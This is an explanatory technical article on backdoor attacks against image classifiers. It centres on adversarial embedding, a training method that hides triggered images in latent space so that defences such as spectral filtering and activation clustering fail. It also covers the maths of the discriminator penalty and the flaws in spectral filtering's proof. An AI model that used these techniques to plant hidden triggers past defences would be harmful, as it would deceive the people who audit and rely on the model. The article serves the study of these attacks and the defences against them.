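# Adversarial backdoor embedding and the defences it defeats: spectral signatures, activation clustering and pruning

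## What a backdoor is and why it shows in a network's activations

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden rule that assigns any input containing a certain pattern, the trigger, to a class the attacker chose, the target class. On all other inputs, the classifier behaves like one without a backdoor. The trigger can be as simple as a white square in the corner of a photograph or a sticker on a road sign, but ordinary testing does not reveal it because only the attacker knows what it is. Several well-known defences therefore compare activations, the numbers that a hidden layer outputs for each image, and search for images whose activations differ from those of other images in the same class.

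Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, trained backdoored networks so that this difference largely disappears. One of their comparisons uses VGG, a convolutional network with 19 weight layers, and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They started with a standard backdoor, one not designed to evade defences. A defence called spectral filtering then removed suspicious training images based on their activations, and a new network trained on the remaining images sent only 1.5% of triggered test images to the target class. When they instead trained the first network to hide the difference, which they call adversarial embedding, the same procedure left the figure at 97.3%. Both runs used the same trigger and differed only in how they trained the network whose activations the filter inspected.

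### The parts of a classifier

The network can be split into a feature extractor H and a classifier C. H turns an image x into a vector of numbers, H(x), called the image's latent representation. C turns that vector into a probability for each class, so the whole model is f(x) = C(H(x)). Each layer i of H multiplies the previous layer's activations by learned weights w_i, adds a learned bias b_i and applies a fixed non-linear function φ. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early and much-used demonstration of backdoors, writes this as a_i = φ(w_i a_(i−1) + b_i), where a_0 is the input image.

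The cut can come after any hidden layer. Defenders usually make it just before the last layer, where the features are most abstract, and C is then a single linear layer.

C's only input is H(x), the image's latent representation, so a trigger can change the prediction only by changing H(x). If the network classifies a triggered truck as a bird, the truck's representation must therefore have moved away from those of ordinary trucks. But the defences also need it to be separate from those of ordinary birds, and this argument doesn't show that it is.

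Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, write it as the probability Pr(f(x_b) = y_t), where x_b is a triggered input and y_t is the target class, and give 90% as an example of a high value. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and the attacker wants it to match that of a model without the backdoor.

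A success rate slightly above zero does not prove that a backdoor survives. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, the source of the filter above, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) also trained networks on clean data and tested them on triggered images. These networks misclassified between 0% and 8% of the images as the class an attack would have targeted, depending on the classes and the trigger. The 1.5% that Tan and Shokri measured after filtering a standard backdoor is within that range.

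### One image through training and testing

Two public datasets recur in the experiments. One is CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). It is split into 50,000 training images (5,000 per class) and 10,000 test images.

GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, contains 51,839 colour photographs of road signs, 39,209 for training and 12,630 for testing. They are divided into 43 classes, and the number of photographs varies by class. The originals range from 15×15 to 250×250 pixels, and Tan and Shokri resized them all to 32×32.

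In Tan and Shokri's attack, the attacker poisons a CIFAR-10 training image, such as a photograph of a truck, by painting a white 4×4 square in the bottom right corner and changing the label to class 2, which is "bird" when the classes are numbered from zero. The picture still plainly shows a truck. Tan and Shokri poisoned 5% of the training images this way, which left the bird class with 2,241 poisoned samples, 31% of all the images under that label. Tran and colleagues, whose test cases included truck-to-bird, report that as few as 250 poisoned images, against 5,000 clean ones in the target class, can push the success rate above 90%.

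During training, the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures the gap between the network's predictions and the labels. For the poisoned truck, the loss falls only if the prediction moves towards "bird". Treating wheels or a cab as signs of a bird would make the network misclassify the thousands of untouched trucks labelled "truck". The mislabelled trucks, ships and frogs all have a white square that the other images lack, so the adjustments connect the square to "bird".

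This happens early in training. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), which introduced a method for training clean models on poisoned data, tracked the training loss under nine attacks. It reports that in every case the loss on backdoored examples fell much faster than the loss on clean ones within the first few epochs (passes through the training set), although some attacks slowed the effect.

At test time, the attacker takes a truck photograph that the network has never seen. The network labels it "truck", but switches to "bird" when the attacker adds the square. It still labels ordinary birds correctly, so an owner who tests it on ordinary photographs finds nothing wrong. Gu and colleagues trained backdoored networks on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel as the trigger. On clean images, the error rate of these networks was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network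 without a backdoor, and sometimes lower. The trigger failed at most 0.09% of the time. They also photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and their backdoored traffic-sign network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

### Why the two groups come apart

After training, a defender can collect the latent representations of all the training images labelled "bird". With a standard backdoor, these tend to fall into two groups, the real birds and the poisoned samples. Researchers have offered a few overlapping explanations for this.

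Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the premise that a backdoored network gives clean and triggered images the same label for different reasons. It recognises a real bird by features it has learned to associate with birds, but when it labels a truck image with the trigger as a bird, it has found truck features and the trigger. Tan and Shokri likewise say that a triggered image has the high-level features of its true class in addition to the trigger, so one would expect its latent representation to differ considerably from that of a clean image in the target class.

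A 4×4 trigger covers only 16 of an image's 1,024 pixels, a small change compared with the variety among birds, but Tran and colleagues argue that training amplifies it. The trigger alone is a strong indicator of the label, so a network that boosts the trigger's signal fits the training data better. Their experiments support this. When they ran their detection method on the raw pixels, the signal was too weak to detect, even with the trigger always in the same place, but the poisoned samples stood out in the learned representations of the same images. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, give the intuition that the trigger's signal has to overwhelm every other signal in an image to push it out of its true class.

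Gu and colleagues had already seen a similar effect in individual neurons. In the last convolutional layer of a traffic-sign network, they found three groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present. The trigger did not affect the other neurons in that layer. Scaling up the input weights of the three groups made the backdoor stronger, which is decent evidence that these neurons helped cause the backdoor behaviour and were not just correlated with it.

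The other explanation that Qi and colleagues discuss is that the backdoor is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses this word for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Here the rule would be "white square means bird". This rule has nothing to do with how the network tells birds from trucks, so the network in effect learns two unrelated tasks. There is then no reason for the images of one task to share latent representations with those of the other. The fast drop in loss on triggered examples is consistent with this explanation, since a task that ignores the content of the image should be easy to learn.

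Pressed to the limit, these accounts conflict. A network that ignored everything but the square would give triggered trucks and triggered ships much the same latent representation, whereas Chen, Carvalho and colleagues expect the truck features to survive. Qi and colleagues call their two perspectives heuristic and complementary, and they do not measure how much each contributes. For a defender this hardly matters, as either would produce a separate group. It matters more to an attacker, who has to decide whether to weaken the trigger's signal or to tie the backdoor to the ordinary features of the image. (Qi and colleagues try to do both, using poisoned data alone.)

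*Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li et al., 2022) reports the most informative experiment on the cause. Networks were trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images in two ways: normally, with labels, and with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that learns features from the images alone. In two-dimensional maps of the latent representations, the poisoned samples formed their own cluster after training with labels, but lay close to images of their true class after training without them. Poisoned trucks, for example, lay among other trucks. The result held both for an attack that changes labels and for one that leaves them correct.

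Maps of this type show neighbourhoods well but distances badly, so the evidence is qualitative. SimCLR also distorts the training images heavily, which, as Huang and colleagues note, damages the trigger, so the missing labels may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, the experiment indicates that the separation comes from ordinary supervised training and is not fixed by the images themselves. The classification loss does not require the separation either, since H(x) can fall anywhere on the bird side of C's boundary. An attacker who writes the loss can therefore add a penalty on the separation. Adversarial embedding does this with a second network trained to distinguish triggered from clean latent representations.

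Qi and colleagues call the defences' premise the latent separability assumption. Under this assumption, the poisoned and clean samples of the target class form separate clusters in a backdoored model's latent space, while the samples of any other class form a single cluster. They found this pattern across a diverse set of existing attacks on CIFAR-10. More recently, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, describe separable representations as widely observed among existing attacks, and *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) still uses two such clusters to identify poisoned CIFAR-10 images.

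Studies differ on which layer shows the pattern best. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues got better detection on handwritten digits from the last hidden layer alone than when they included earlier layers. Tran and colleagues removed the most poisoned images, on average, using a slightly earlier layer. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) cites previous work reporting that clean and poisoned features can differ most at an even earlier layer. The last hidden layer is a sensible default, but a defence that checks only that layer can miss a backdoor visible in another.

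### Who trains the model

Whether any of this helps a defender depends on what the attacker controls. The literature has two main cases.

A data-only attacker can alter some of the training samples but does not train the model. The attacker might be a crowdworker, a dishonest data curator or an insider on a data collection team. Chen, Liu and colleagues assumed the attacker knew nothing about the victim's model or training data, and found that about 50 poisoned images among some 600,000 were enough for a success rate above 90% on face recognition. Tran and colleagues assume the attacker has access to the training data and knows the architecture and training algorithm, but the user still runs the training.

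The defender against this attacker has the whole dataset, including the poisoned samples, and the model she trained on it. She can filter the data, change the training method and retrain. She may not have a set of images that she knows to be clean. Activation clustering, the method of Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, doesn't need one, and neither does the defence that Huang and colleagues built on their self-supervised result.

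A training-control attacker trains the model and hands it over. Gu and colleagues describe two ways this happens. In one, the user outsources the training. She specifies the architecture, receives the trained weights, and accepts them if their accuracy on her held-out validation set reaches a threshold. In the other, she downloads a trained model from an online repository and adapts it to her task. The attacker can add poisoned samples, change the learning rate or any other part of the training procedure, or set weights by hand, but must keep to the user's architecture and meet her accuracy threshold.

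This defender has the model and usually some clean images, such as her validation set. The attacker keeps the poisoned samples, so the defender has no contaminated dataset to filter and has to inspect or repair the model itself. The clean images matter because 15 of the 17 defences that Xu, Liu and colleagues tested need clean data.

Tan and Shokri's attacker controls training, which makes the 97.3% figure harder to interpret. Spectral filtering and activation clustering come from papers in which the user trains the network on the suspect data herself. In Tan and Shokri's tests, the defender has the poisoned dataset but filters it using latent representations from the network the attacker trained. If she trained her own network on those images in the ordinary way, she would get a standard backdoor, for which the filter cut the success rate to 1.5%. Their pruning test, in which the defender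 disables suspicious neurons in the finished model, doesn't have this mismatch because pruning needs only the model and some clean images.

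## Training a model to hide its backdoor

Tan and Shokri add the penalty on separation to the loss by training the classifier alongside a discriminator, a second network that predicts from an image's latent representation whether the image carries the trigger. The classifier's loss falls as the discriminator's predictions get worse.

### Two networks with opposed goals

The discriminator D receives only H(x), not the image or its label, and estimates the probability that x carries the trigger. The attacker planted the triggers, so for every training image she knows B(x), which is 1 if the image has the trigger and 0 if it does not. Training adjusts D's weights to reduce the loss L_D(D(H(x)), B(x)), which is low when D's estimate is close to B(x).

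The classifier f, which consists of H and C, trains on a different loss:

L(f(x), y) − λ L_D(D(H(x)), B(x))

The first term is the usual classification loss. The label y comes from the poisoned training set, so this term trains the model on both the ordinary task and the backdoor. The second term is the discriminator's loss with a minus sign, so worse estimates from D lower the classifier's total loss. The attacker chooses λ, a positive number that sets how much extra classification loss she will accept for a given increase in the discriminator's loss.

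C does not affect the second term, because D receives the representation before C processes it. Training therefore hides the backdoor only through H, whose weights affect both terms.

If L_D is the cross-entropy loss, it equals −ln D(H(x)) for a triggered image and −ln(1 − D(H(x))) for a clean one. If D outputs 0.9 for the poisoned truck, its loss on that image is about 0.1. If H then moves the truck's representation to where D outputs 0.3, D's loss rises to about 1.2 and the classifier's total loss falls by about 1.1λ. The first term keeps the representation on the bird side of C's boundary. The clean images on that side are real birds, so moving the truck's representation among theirs satisfies both terms.

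The second term also acts on clean images. D's loss on a real bird rises when D outputs a high probability of a trigger, so H can lower the total by making its representations of real birds resemble those of triggered trucks. The objective does not determine which group's representations move. A data-only attacker has much less control over how the network represents clean images, because she can influence it only through the samples she alters.

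The discriminator D has to keep training throughout, because H could learn to map triggered images to a region that a fixed D classifies as clean. The triggered images might still form a tight group there, which a new discriminator would easily detect.

When λ is zero, the objective is that of a standard backdoor. If λ is very large, H could do best by giving every image the same representation, which would prevent D from detecting poisoned images but also prevent C from classifying any images. A useful value lies in between and depends on the data and the model.

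Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) address this balance directly in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*. Their loss has separate terms for the ordinary task, the backdoor and the evasion of defences, each multiplied by its own coefficient. They point out that fixed coefficients may not strike the best balance between conflicting goals, although an attacker who controls training can try several sets and keep the one that gives the best accuracy. Their attacker can't do this, so their code recomputes the coefficients during training. It computes each loss's gradient, the direction of change in the network's weights that raises that loss fastest. It then picks the non-negative coefficients, summing to 1, that make the combined gradient as short as possible. If some small change to the network's weights would reduce all the losses at once, this method finds one.

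Their attacker tampers with the code that computes the loss, and the victim then trains the model on her own data. So an attacker may be able to add an evasion term without training the model himself. But this code creates the triggered images during training, so the victim's stored dataset never contains them, and a filter that searches it for poisoned samples has nothing to remove. Tan and Shokri test the filters in a case where the defender has the poisoned dataset and the network was trained with a hidden objective. To create that case, the attacker would have to tamper with both the data and the training.

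### The shared set-up

Tan and Shokri use two architectures, VGG-19 and DenseNet, on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. In VGG-19, each layer passes its output only to the next layer. DenseNet groups its layers into blocks, and each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. As in the truck example above, the attack puts a white 4×4 square on 5% of the training images and uses a single target class.

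The baseline is a standard backdoor with the same trigger, trained on the classification loss alone. If a defence works on the baseline but fails on the adversarially trained network, the discriminator term is the likely cause, though ordinary variation between training runs may also contribute. The attack uses a modified objective against pruning.

The comparison is clean but narrow. The trigger is conspicuous, always in the same place and easy for a network to learn, and 5% is far more poison than Tran and colleagues needed in some of their CIFAR-10 attacks. A large poisoned group gives the discriminator many triggered examples to learn from, but also gives a filter a large group to find. The experiments don't show how the balance between these effects would change with a much smaller group.

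### What the discriminator measures

The standard argument for generative adversarial networks, which also train one network to fool another, shows what H would achieve against a perfect opponent. The version used here accounts for unequal numbers of clean and triggered images.

Let π be the share of triggered images among those that D receives. Let p₁(z) be the density of triggered images at the representation z, and p₀(z) the density of clean ones. The estimate with the lowest expected cross-entropy loss is the actual proportion of triggered images among all the images at z:

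D*(z) = π p₁(z) / (π p₁(z) + (1 − π) p₀(z))

Substituting D* into the loss gives its average value:

average loss of D* = h(π) − JS(p₁, p₀)

Here h(π) = −π ln π − (1 − π) ln(1 − π) is the loss of a discriminator that ignores the representation and always outputs π. JS is a weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions:

JS(p₁, p₀) = π KL(p₁ ‖ m) + (1 − π) KL(p₀ ‖ m), with m = π p₁ + (1 − π) p₀

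KL(p ‖ m), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(p/m) over points drawn from p. JS is zero when the two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, h(π), when they don't overlap. Since h(π) is fixed, raising the loss of a perfect discriminator is the same as reducing the divergence between triggered and clean representations.

The weighting limits how much H can gain from hiding. If D receives the whole CIFAR-10 training set, with 2,241 poisoned samples among 50,000 images, π is about 0.045 and h(π) about 0.183, compared with 0.693 if the two groups were equal in size. H can therefore gain at most 0.183λ per image. A discriminator that labels every image clean is also right 95.5% of the time, so accuracy alone would be almost useless for measuring how well the triggered images are hidden.

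A real discriminator is not D*. It has a limited number of neurons, learns from a finite sample and has to follow representations that change as H trains. Its average loss on the same distribution, call it ℓ, can't be lower than that of D*, so ℓ ≥ h(π) − JS and therefore

JS ≥ h(π) − ℓ

A low loss proves that the groups differ. When the loss is high, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so the inequality proves nothing. The discriminator may have failed because no difference remained, or because it was too small or had trained too little. A fairer test would freeze H and train new discriminators, some of them larger, on its representations. If any succeeded, they would reveal a remaining difference, but the distributions might still differ even if all of them failed.

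In Tan and Shokri's results for VGG on GTSRB, a clear difference between the representations of clean and poisoned images remained after adversarial embedding. Automatically dividing the representations into two clusters still matched the true split fairly well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.642, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance. Clustering does not use the labels B(x) from which the discriminator learned.

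### A limit on how closely the groups can match

The structure of the classifier limits even a perfect H. The derivation below is not Tan and Shokri's, and it uses only the fact that C has no input except H(x).

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any one set of outcomes. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Let P₁ be the distribution of H(x) for triggered images, P₀ the distribution for clean images, and A the set of representations that C assigns to the target class. A is one of the sets over which the definition takes the maximum, so

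TV(P₁, P₀) ≥ |P₁(A) − P₀(A)|

P₁(A) is the attack success rate, and P₀(A) is the share of clean images that the model assigns to the target class. With ten classes of equal size and an accurate model, P₀(A) is about 0.10, so an attack success rate of 97% means the distance is at least 0.87. On GTSRB, a class of average size holds one forty-third of the photographs, so the bound is about 0.95.

A value of 0.87 is large enough that, on an equal mix of clean and triggered images, a crude rule that calls an image triggered whenever the model labels it "bird" would be right 93.5% of the time. Training H cannot defeat this rule without weakening the backdoor or reducing the model's accuracy on clean images.

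That rule is useless to a defender, though, because it also flags every real bird. The defender needs to separate triggered images from clean images of the target class, and the limit almost disappears for that comparison. If the model recognises 95% of real birds and sends 97% of triggered images to "bird", the distance need only be 0.02. On training images, which a network usually fits almost perfectly, both figures are close to 1, so the limit is close to 0. The classifier's structure therefore doesn't rule out such a match, though this doesn't show that H can achieve it. Spectral filtering and activation clustering both compare images under the same label, so the limit doesn't protect them.

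In a network such as VGG, each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output alone. A layer can't restore a difference between two distributions that an earlier layer removed, so the total variation distance between them can fall from one layer to the next but never rise. A close match at H(x) is therefore compatible with a large difference in earlier layers, and detectors that read those layers have, in principle, at least as much information for telling the distributions apart.

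### Which clean images the discriminator receives

It therefore matters whether D compares triggered images with clean images of every class or only of the target class. Tan and Shokri define B(x) by the presence of the trigger and don't specify which clean images D receives.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks and defences, includes an implementation of the method. Its documentation describes a discriminator with two hidden layers, of 256 and 128 neurons by default, attached to a layer that the user names. According to the documentation, the attack returns the data, the labels and the "backdoor labels" used to train the model. This suggests one backdoor label for every training image, in which case D would receive clean images of all classes, but the documentation doesn't state this. The implementation can also differ from the original code, so it doesn't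 establish which images D received in the published experiments.

A simplified calculation shows what depends on the answer. Suppose that D receives all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and that H keeps the ten clean classes in separate regions. Suppose also that triggered images in the region of a clean class have the same distribution as that class, and that C and D both give the best possible estimates. The triggered images could then lie in three places:

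| Position of the triggered images | Classification loss | Discriminator's loss | Classifier's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A region of their own | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Among the real birds | 0 | 0.090 | −0.090λ |
| Among clean images of their true class | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.178 − 0.178λ |

Hiding triggered images among the birds achieves only about half of the possible 0.183, because D can still rule out a trigger for every image outside the bird region. Inside that region, 31% of the images carry the trigger, so D's best output for all of them is 0.31.

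In the last row, the network ignores the trigger. A triggered truck lies among ordinary trucks, and C, which can't distinguish them, gives the whole region roughly a 95% probability of "truck" and 5% of "bird". The backdoor is nearly perfectly hidden but no longer works. The total in that row is lower than the total for hiding among the birds once λ exceeds about 2, and the toolbox's default λ is 10. At that weight, with ideal networks and clean images from every class, the objective would therefore favour having no backdoor over a complete one hidden among the birds.

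If D receives only real birds as its clean examples, the conflict disappears. D can then easily recognise triggered trucks that lie among ordinary trucks, since it never receives an ordinary truck. At any positive λ, the best of the three positions for the triggered trucks is among the birds, which is also the position that makes the backdoor work.

Training may not reach the ideal result in either case, because the network learns the rule "white square means bird" early, the discriminator is imperfect, and small adjustments to the weights may never turn a working backdoor into a network that ignores the trigger. Still, the calculation shows that a bigger λ does not necessarily hide the backdoor better, and that two implementations of the same formula can push the network toward different results.

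### Distances in place of a discriminator

Later attackers who control training replaced the discriminator with a formula for the distance between the two groups. Doan and colleagues' Wasserstein Backdoor (2021) uses the Wasserstein distance, and Xia and colleagues (2022) use the maximum mean discrepancy. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification*, describe Doan and colleagues' attack as hiding the triggered images in both image space and latent space, which should make them hard to detect by eye or from the model's activations.

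The Wasserstein distance treats each distribution as a pile of earth. It is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move the earth to turn one pile into the other. The maximum mean discrepancy starts from a similarity function k, called a kernel, and compares the average similarity within each group with the average similarity between them:

MMD² = E[k(u, u′)] + E[k(v, v′)] − 2E[k(u, v)]

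Here u and u′ are representations of independent triggered images, v and v′ are representations of independent clean images, and E denotes an average. For a suitable kernel, the result is zero only if the triggered and clean representations have the same distribution.

Both distances help with a weakness of the discriminator. When D separates the groups with near certainty, moving a representation slightly hardly changes D's loss, so H receives almost no gradient. The Wasserstein distance still falls steadily as two separate groups move closer together. The maximum mean discrepancy can do the same if its kernel is wide enough, and the attacker can compute it directly from a batch of images without training a discriminator.

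A small distance can mislead, however. Suppose that H divides all its outputs by 1,000 and C multiplies its weights by 1,000. Every prediction stays the same, but the Wasserstein distance shrinks by a factor of 1,000. With a typical fixed kernel, the maximum mean discrepancy also becomes tiny, because all the points now lie close together. The total variation distance doesn't change, and neither do the results of defences that compare the images with one another, since the images' relative positions are the same. An attacker therefore has to judge the distance against the spread of the clean images, and a reader should do the same with any distance reported in a paper.

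The limit from C also applies to these methods because it doesn't depend on how the attacker trained H. If the distance compares triggered images with clean images of every class, the penalty again works partly against the backdoor.

Zhang and colleagues instead leave H unchanged. Their attacker starts with a clean model and changes only the final layer, under the guise of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). The attacker finds representations in the gaps between classes, close to the target class, and extends C's boundary for that class to include them. The attacker then makes triggered images whose representations approximate those points. The attack succeeded on 94% to 100% of triggered images across four datasets.

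Zhang and colleagues report that their triggered images resemble clean ones in both image space and latent space. Their attack aims at gaps between classes, where clean images should be sparse, whereas adversarial embedding pulls triggered images towards places where clean images are common. The resemblance in their attack therefore depends more on how close the attacker can get to the target class. An advantage of their attack is that a user who compares the model with the original finds only one altered layer.

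### Task similarity and detectability

The methods above try to make two sets of representations alike. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, ask a broader question: how different is the whole task of a backdoored model from the task of a clean one? They describe a task by the joint distribution of its inputs and outputs, meaning how often each input occurs together with each label. Their "backdoor distance" between the two distributions D and D′ is

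sup over h of (E_D[h(x, y)] − E_D′[h(x, y)])

where h ranges over all functions with values between 0 and 1, and "sup" means the largest value that the expression can approach. This is the total variation distance again, now applied to inputs and labels instead of latent representations. Choosing an h is like choosing a detector, and Tang and colleagues approximate the best one with a neural network.

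They argue that a larger distance makes a backdoor easier to detect, and support this with theoretical results and with experiments on four datasets, six detection methods, five existing attacks and an attack of their own. They found that most existing attacks reduced the distance only slightly, because those attacks did not make both the inputs and the outputs of the two tasks more similar. Their own attack, which trains a backdoored model under a chosen limit on the distance, was harder to detect than the existing attacks.

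Their formula shows why an attacker needs both kinds of similarity. The distance is the sum of how much more probable each pair of triggered input and label is in the backdoor task than in the ordinary one. An image with a white square painted in the corner almost never occurs in the ordinary task, so almost nothing is subtracted, whatever label the model gives it. Making the outputs more similar therefore reduces the distance only if the triggered inputs could plausibly occur without an attacker.

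By the same formula, the distance can't exceed the share of triggered inputs in the backdoor task. For a poisoning rate of 5% and a trigger that doesn't occur naturally, the distance is at most about 0.05. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.87 above, which measures triggered images directly against clean ones, regardless of how rare the triggered ones are.

This measure gives the same distance for a standard backdoor and its adversarially trained counterpart in Tan and Shokri's experiments. Both use the same trigger, share of poisoned images and intended labels, and the measure's definition doesn't involve hidden layers. Yet spectral filtering removed the standard backdoor and missed the adversarially trained one. Tang and colleagues claim a correlation between distance and detectability, so one such pair doesn't refute them. But their measure can't predict how well a defence based on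 activations will work against a network whose training has rearranged them.

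## Filtering by spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues proposed spectral filtering, which removes the images with the most unusual latent representations from each class before retraining. It finds the direction in latent space along which a class varies most and measures how far each image lies from the class average in that direction. If the class contains a group of poisoned images far from the clean ones, the distance between the groups causes much of the variation, so this direction tends to run from one group to the other.

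### The algorithm

The user has to choose a hidden layer and supply ε, an upper bound on the poisoned share of a class. The method then has six steps:

1. Train the network on the whole training set and compute the representation H(x_i) of every image under one label.
2. Subtract the average representation of that label from each H(x_i), and stack the results as the rows of a matrix M.
3. Find the top right singular vector of M. This is the unit vector v for which the squared projections of the rows onto v have the largest sum.
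4. Give each image the score τ_i = ((H(x_i) − average) · v)².
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, up to a share of 1.5ε. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every other label, since the user doesn't know which class the attacker chose.
6. Train a new network on the remaining images, starting from random weights.

The factor of 1.5 leaves a margin for clean images that also score highly. With 500 poisoned samples, for example, the filter removes 750 images, at least 250 of them clean.

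Tran and colleagues also tried two simpler scores, the length of each representation and its projection onto a random direction, but the clean and poisoned images overlapped too much on both.

The CIFAR-10 experiments added 250 or 500 poisoned samples to the 5,000 clean images of a target class. In many runs, the filter removed all of them. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, but the retrained network still sent only 2.0% of triggered images to the target class, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. The filter therefore doesn't have to find every poisoned sample, as long as too few remain for the network to relearn the backdoor. That run also had the weakest backdoor before filtering, with an attack success rate of 74%, so the trigger had probably left a fainter signal in the representations. After filtering, clean accuracy was between 92.2% and 93.0%, about the same as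 without an attack.

Researchers still use the method on other kinds of data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), for example, applies it to models trained on program code.

### How the gap appears in the variance

Suppose that a share ε of the images under one label is poisoned, and that the averages of the clean and poisoned groups lie a distance Δ apart. The average of the whole class lies between them, εΔ from the clean average and (1 − ε)Δ from the poisoned one. If each group has variance σ² along the line joining the two averages, the variance of the whole class along that line is

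(1 − ε)(σ² + ε²Δ²) + ε(σ² + (1 − ε)²Δ²) = σ² + ε(1 − ε)Δ²

The gap adds nothing to the variance in directions at right angles to the line.

In Tan and Shokri's CIFAR-10 attack, ε is 0.31, so ε(1 − ε) is about 0.214. If the gap were 10σ, the variance along it would be about 22.4σ², and v would point almost along the gap unless the clean images varied greatly in some other direction. If the gap were only 0.5σ, the variance would be about 1.05σ². Then v could instead follow any direction with slightly more variance, which might have nothing to do with the trigger. These gaps are illustrative, not measured, but adversarial embedding should shrink the actual gap.

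Tran and colleagues state a condition under which the filter should succeed. Let σ² now be an upper limit on the variance of each group in every direction. The condition is

Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

They claim that, under this condition, some threshold on the distance from the class average along v separates the groups, with less than a share ε of the clean images beyond it and less than a share ε of the poisoned samples within it. A smaller poisoned group needs a wider gap because it contributes less to the variance. The required gap is about 11σ at a share of 5% and 4.4σ at 31%. For finite samples, they replace the 6 in the condition with 10 and require ε to be below 1/4 and a minimum number of images that grows with the number of dimensions.

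The filter can work even when the poisoned and clean averages are much closer together than this condition requires. In one of their examples, adding poisoned airplanes to the class "bird" moved the class average by 6.19. If 500 of the 5,500 images in the class were poisoned, as in their other figures, the gap between the poisoned and clean averages was 11 times as large, or about 68. The clean birds had a standard deviation of about 17 in their most variable direction, which makes the gap about 4σ, half the 8.1σ that the condition requires for that share of poisoned images. Yet in all their reported ResNet runs with 500 poisoned samples in the bird class, the filter left at most seven of them.

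They also tested whether more varied clean images would make the poisoned samples harder to detect. They merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", and added poisoned automobiles to it. The filter removed every poisoned sample in all eight runs. When they instead added poisoned pets to the class "automobile", at most six remained. So the gap that ordinary training produces survives at least this much extra variety.

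### When the filter measures the wrong direction

The filter can fail even when the poisoned and clean images remain distinguishable. Suppose that 31% of a class is poisoned and the means of the two groups are 3.5 standard deviations apart, using each group's standard deviation along the line between the means. If both groups are normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the means would sort about 96% of the images correctly. The variance of the whole class along that line is about 3.6 times that of either group alone. If the class variance in some unrelated direction, such as brightness, is four times that same single-group variance, v aligns with brightness and the filter misses the poison.

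*Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs an extreme case in which all the poisoned samples lie at one point, and the clean images vary little in the direction of that point but widely in every other direction. As the variance in the other directions grows, v becomes almost perpendicular to the direction that would reveal the poison. *SPECTRE* (2021) addresses this by rescaling the representations with an estimate of the clean variance that a minority of poisoned samples cannot easily distort.

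In Tan and Shokri's VGG network on GTSRB, poisoned samples remained partly distinguishable after adversarial embedding, but the spectral filter failed to remove enough of them.

### Poisoned groups near half of a class

Step 4 squares the projection, so the score doesn't show which side of the class average an image lies on. This hardly matters when the poisoned share is small. At 5%, the poisoned group's centre is 19 times as far from the class average as the clean group's. At 31%, it is 2.2 times as far, and at 46%, Tan and Shokri's figure for GTSRB, it is only 1.2 times as far. When the two distances are this similar, the scores depend heavily on the spread within each group.

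Tran and colleagues state their condition for any ε below 1/2, but it isn't sufficient when the poisoned share is large. Take ε = 0.46 and one-dimensional representations, so that v can't point the wrong way. Put half the clean images at −1 and half at 1, for a variance of 1. The condition requires a gap of 3.61, so put half the poisoned samples at 2.61 and half at 4.61. The class average is then 1.66. Half the clean images are 2.66 away from it and half the poisoned samples are 0.95 away, so no threshold meets the definition. The published proof uses the full gap at a step where the algebra gives (1 − 2ε) times the gap. That factor is 0.9 when the poisoned share is 5% and 0.08 when it is 46%.

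In this example, the unsquared position along v would easily separate the groups. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for models that many parties train together, uses an unsquared score like this and flags images far above the average. But the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so a defender using such a score needs some way to decide which end holds the poisoned images.

Tran and colleagues tested the filter with poisoned samples making up about 5% or 9% of the target class, so the poisoned shares in Tan and Shokri's tests are far outside that range. A larger share increases the variance along the gap between the clean and poisoned groups, which helps the filter find the right direction, but it also moves the class average closer to the poisoned group.

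### The results with and without adversarial embedding

The ranges below cover all four of Tan and Shokri's combinations of architecture and dataset.

| Training of the first network | Poisoned samples left after filtering | Attack success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Standard backdoor | 0.6–2.4% | 0–1.5% |
| Adversarial embedding | 46.9–68.5% | 89.9–97.3% |

The filter worked on every standard backdoor, even though large shares of the data were poisoned, but it failed on every adversarially trained network. The two ranges of results are so far apart that ordinary variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the difference.

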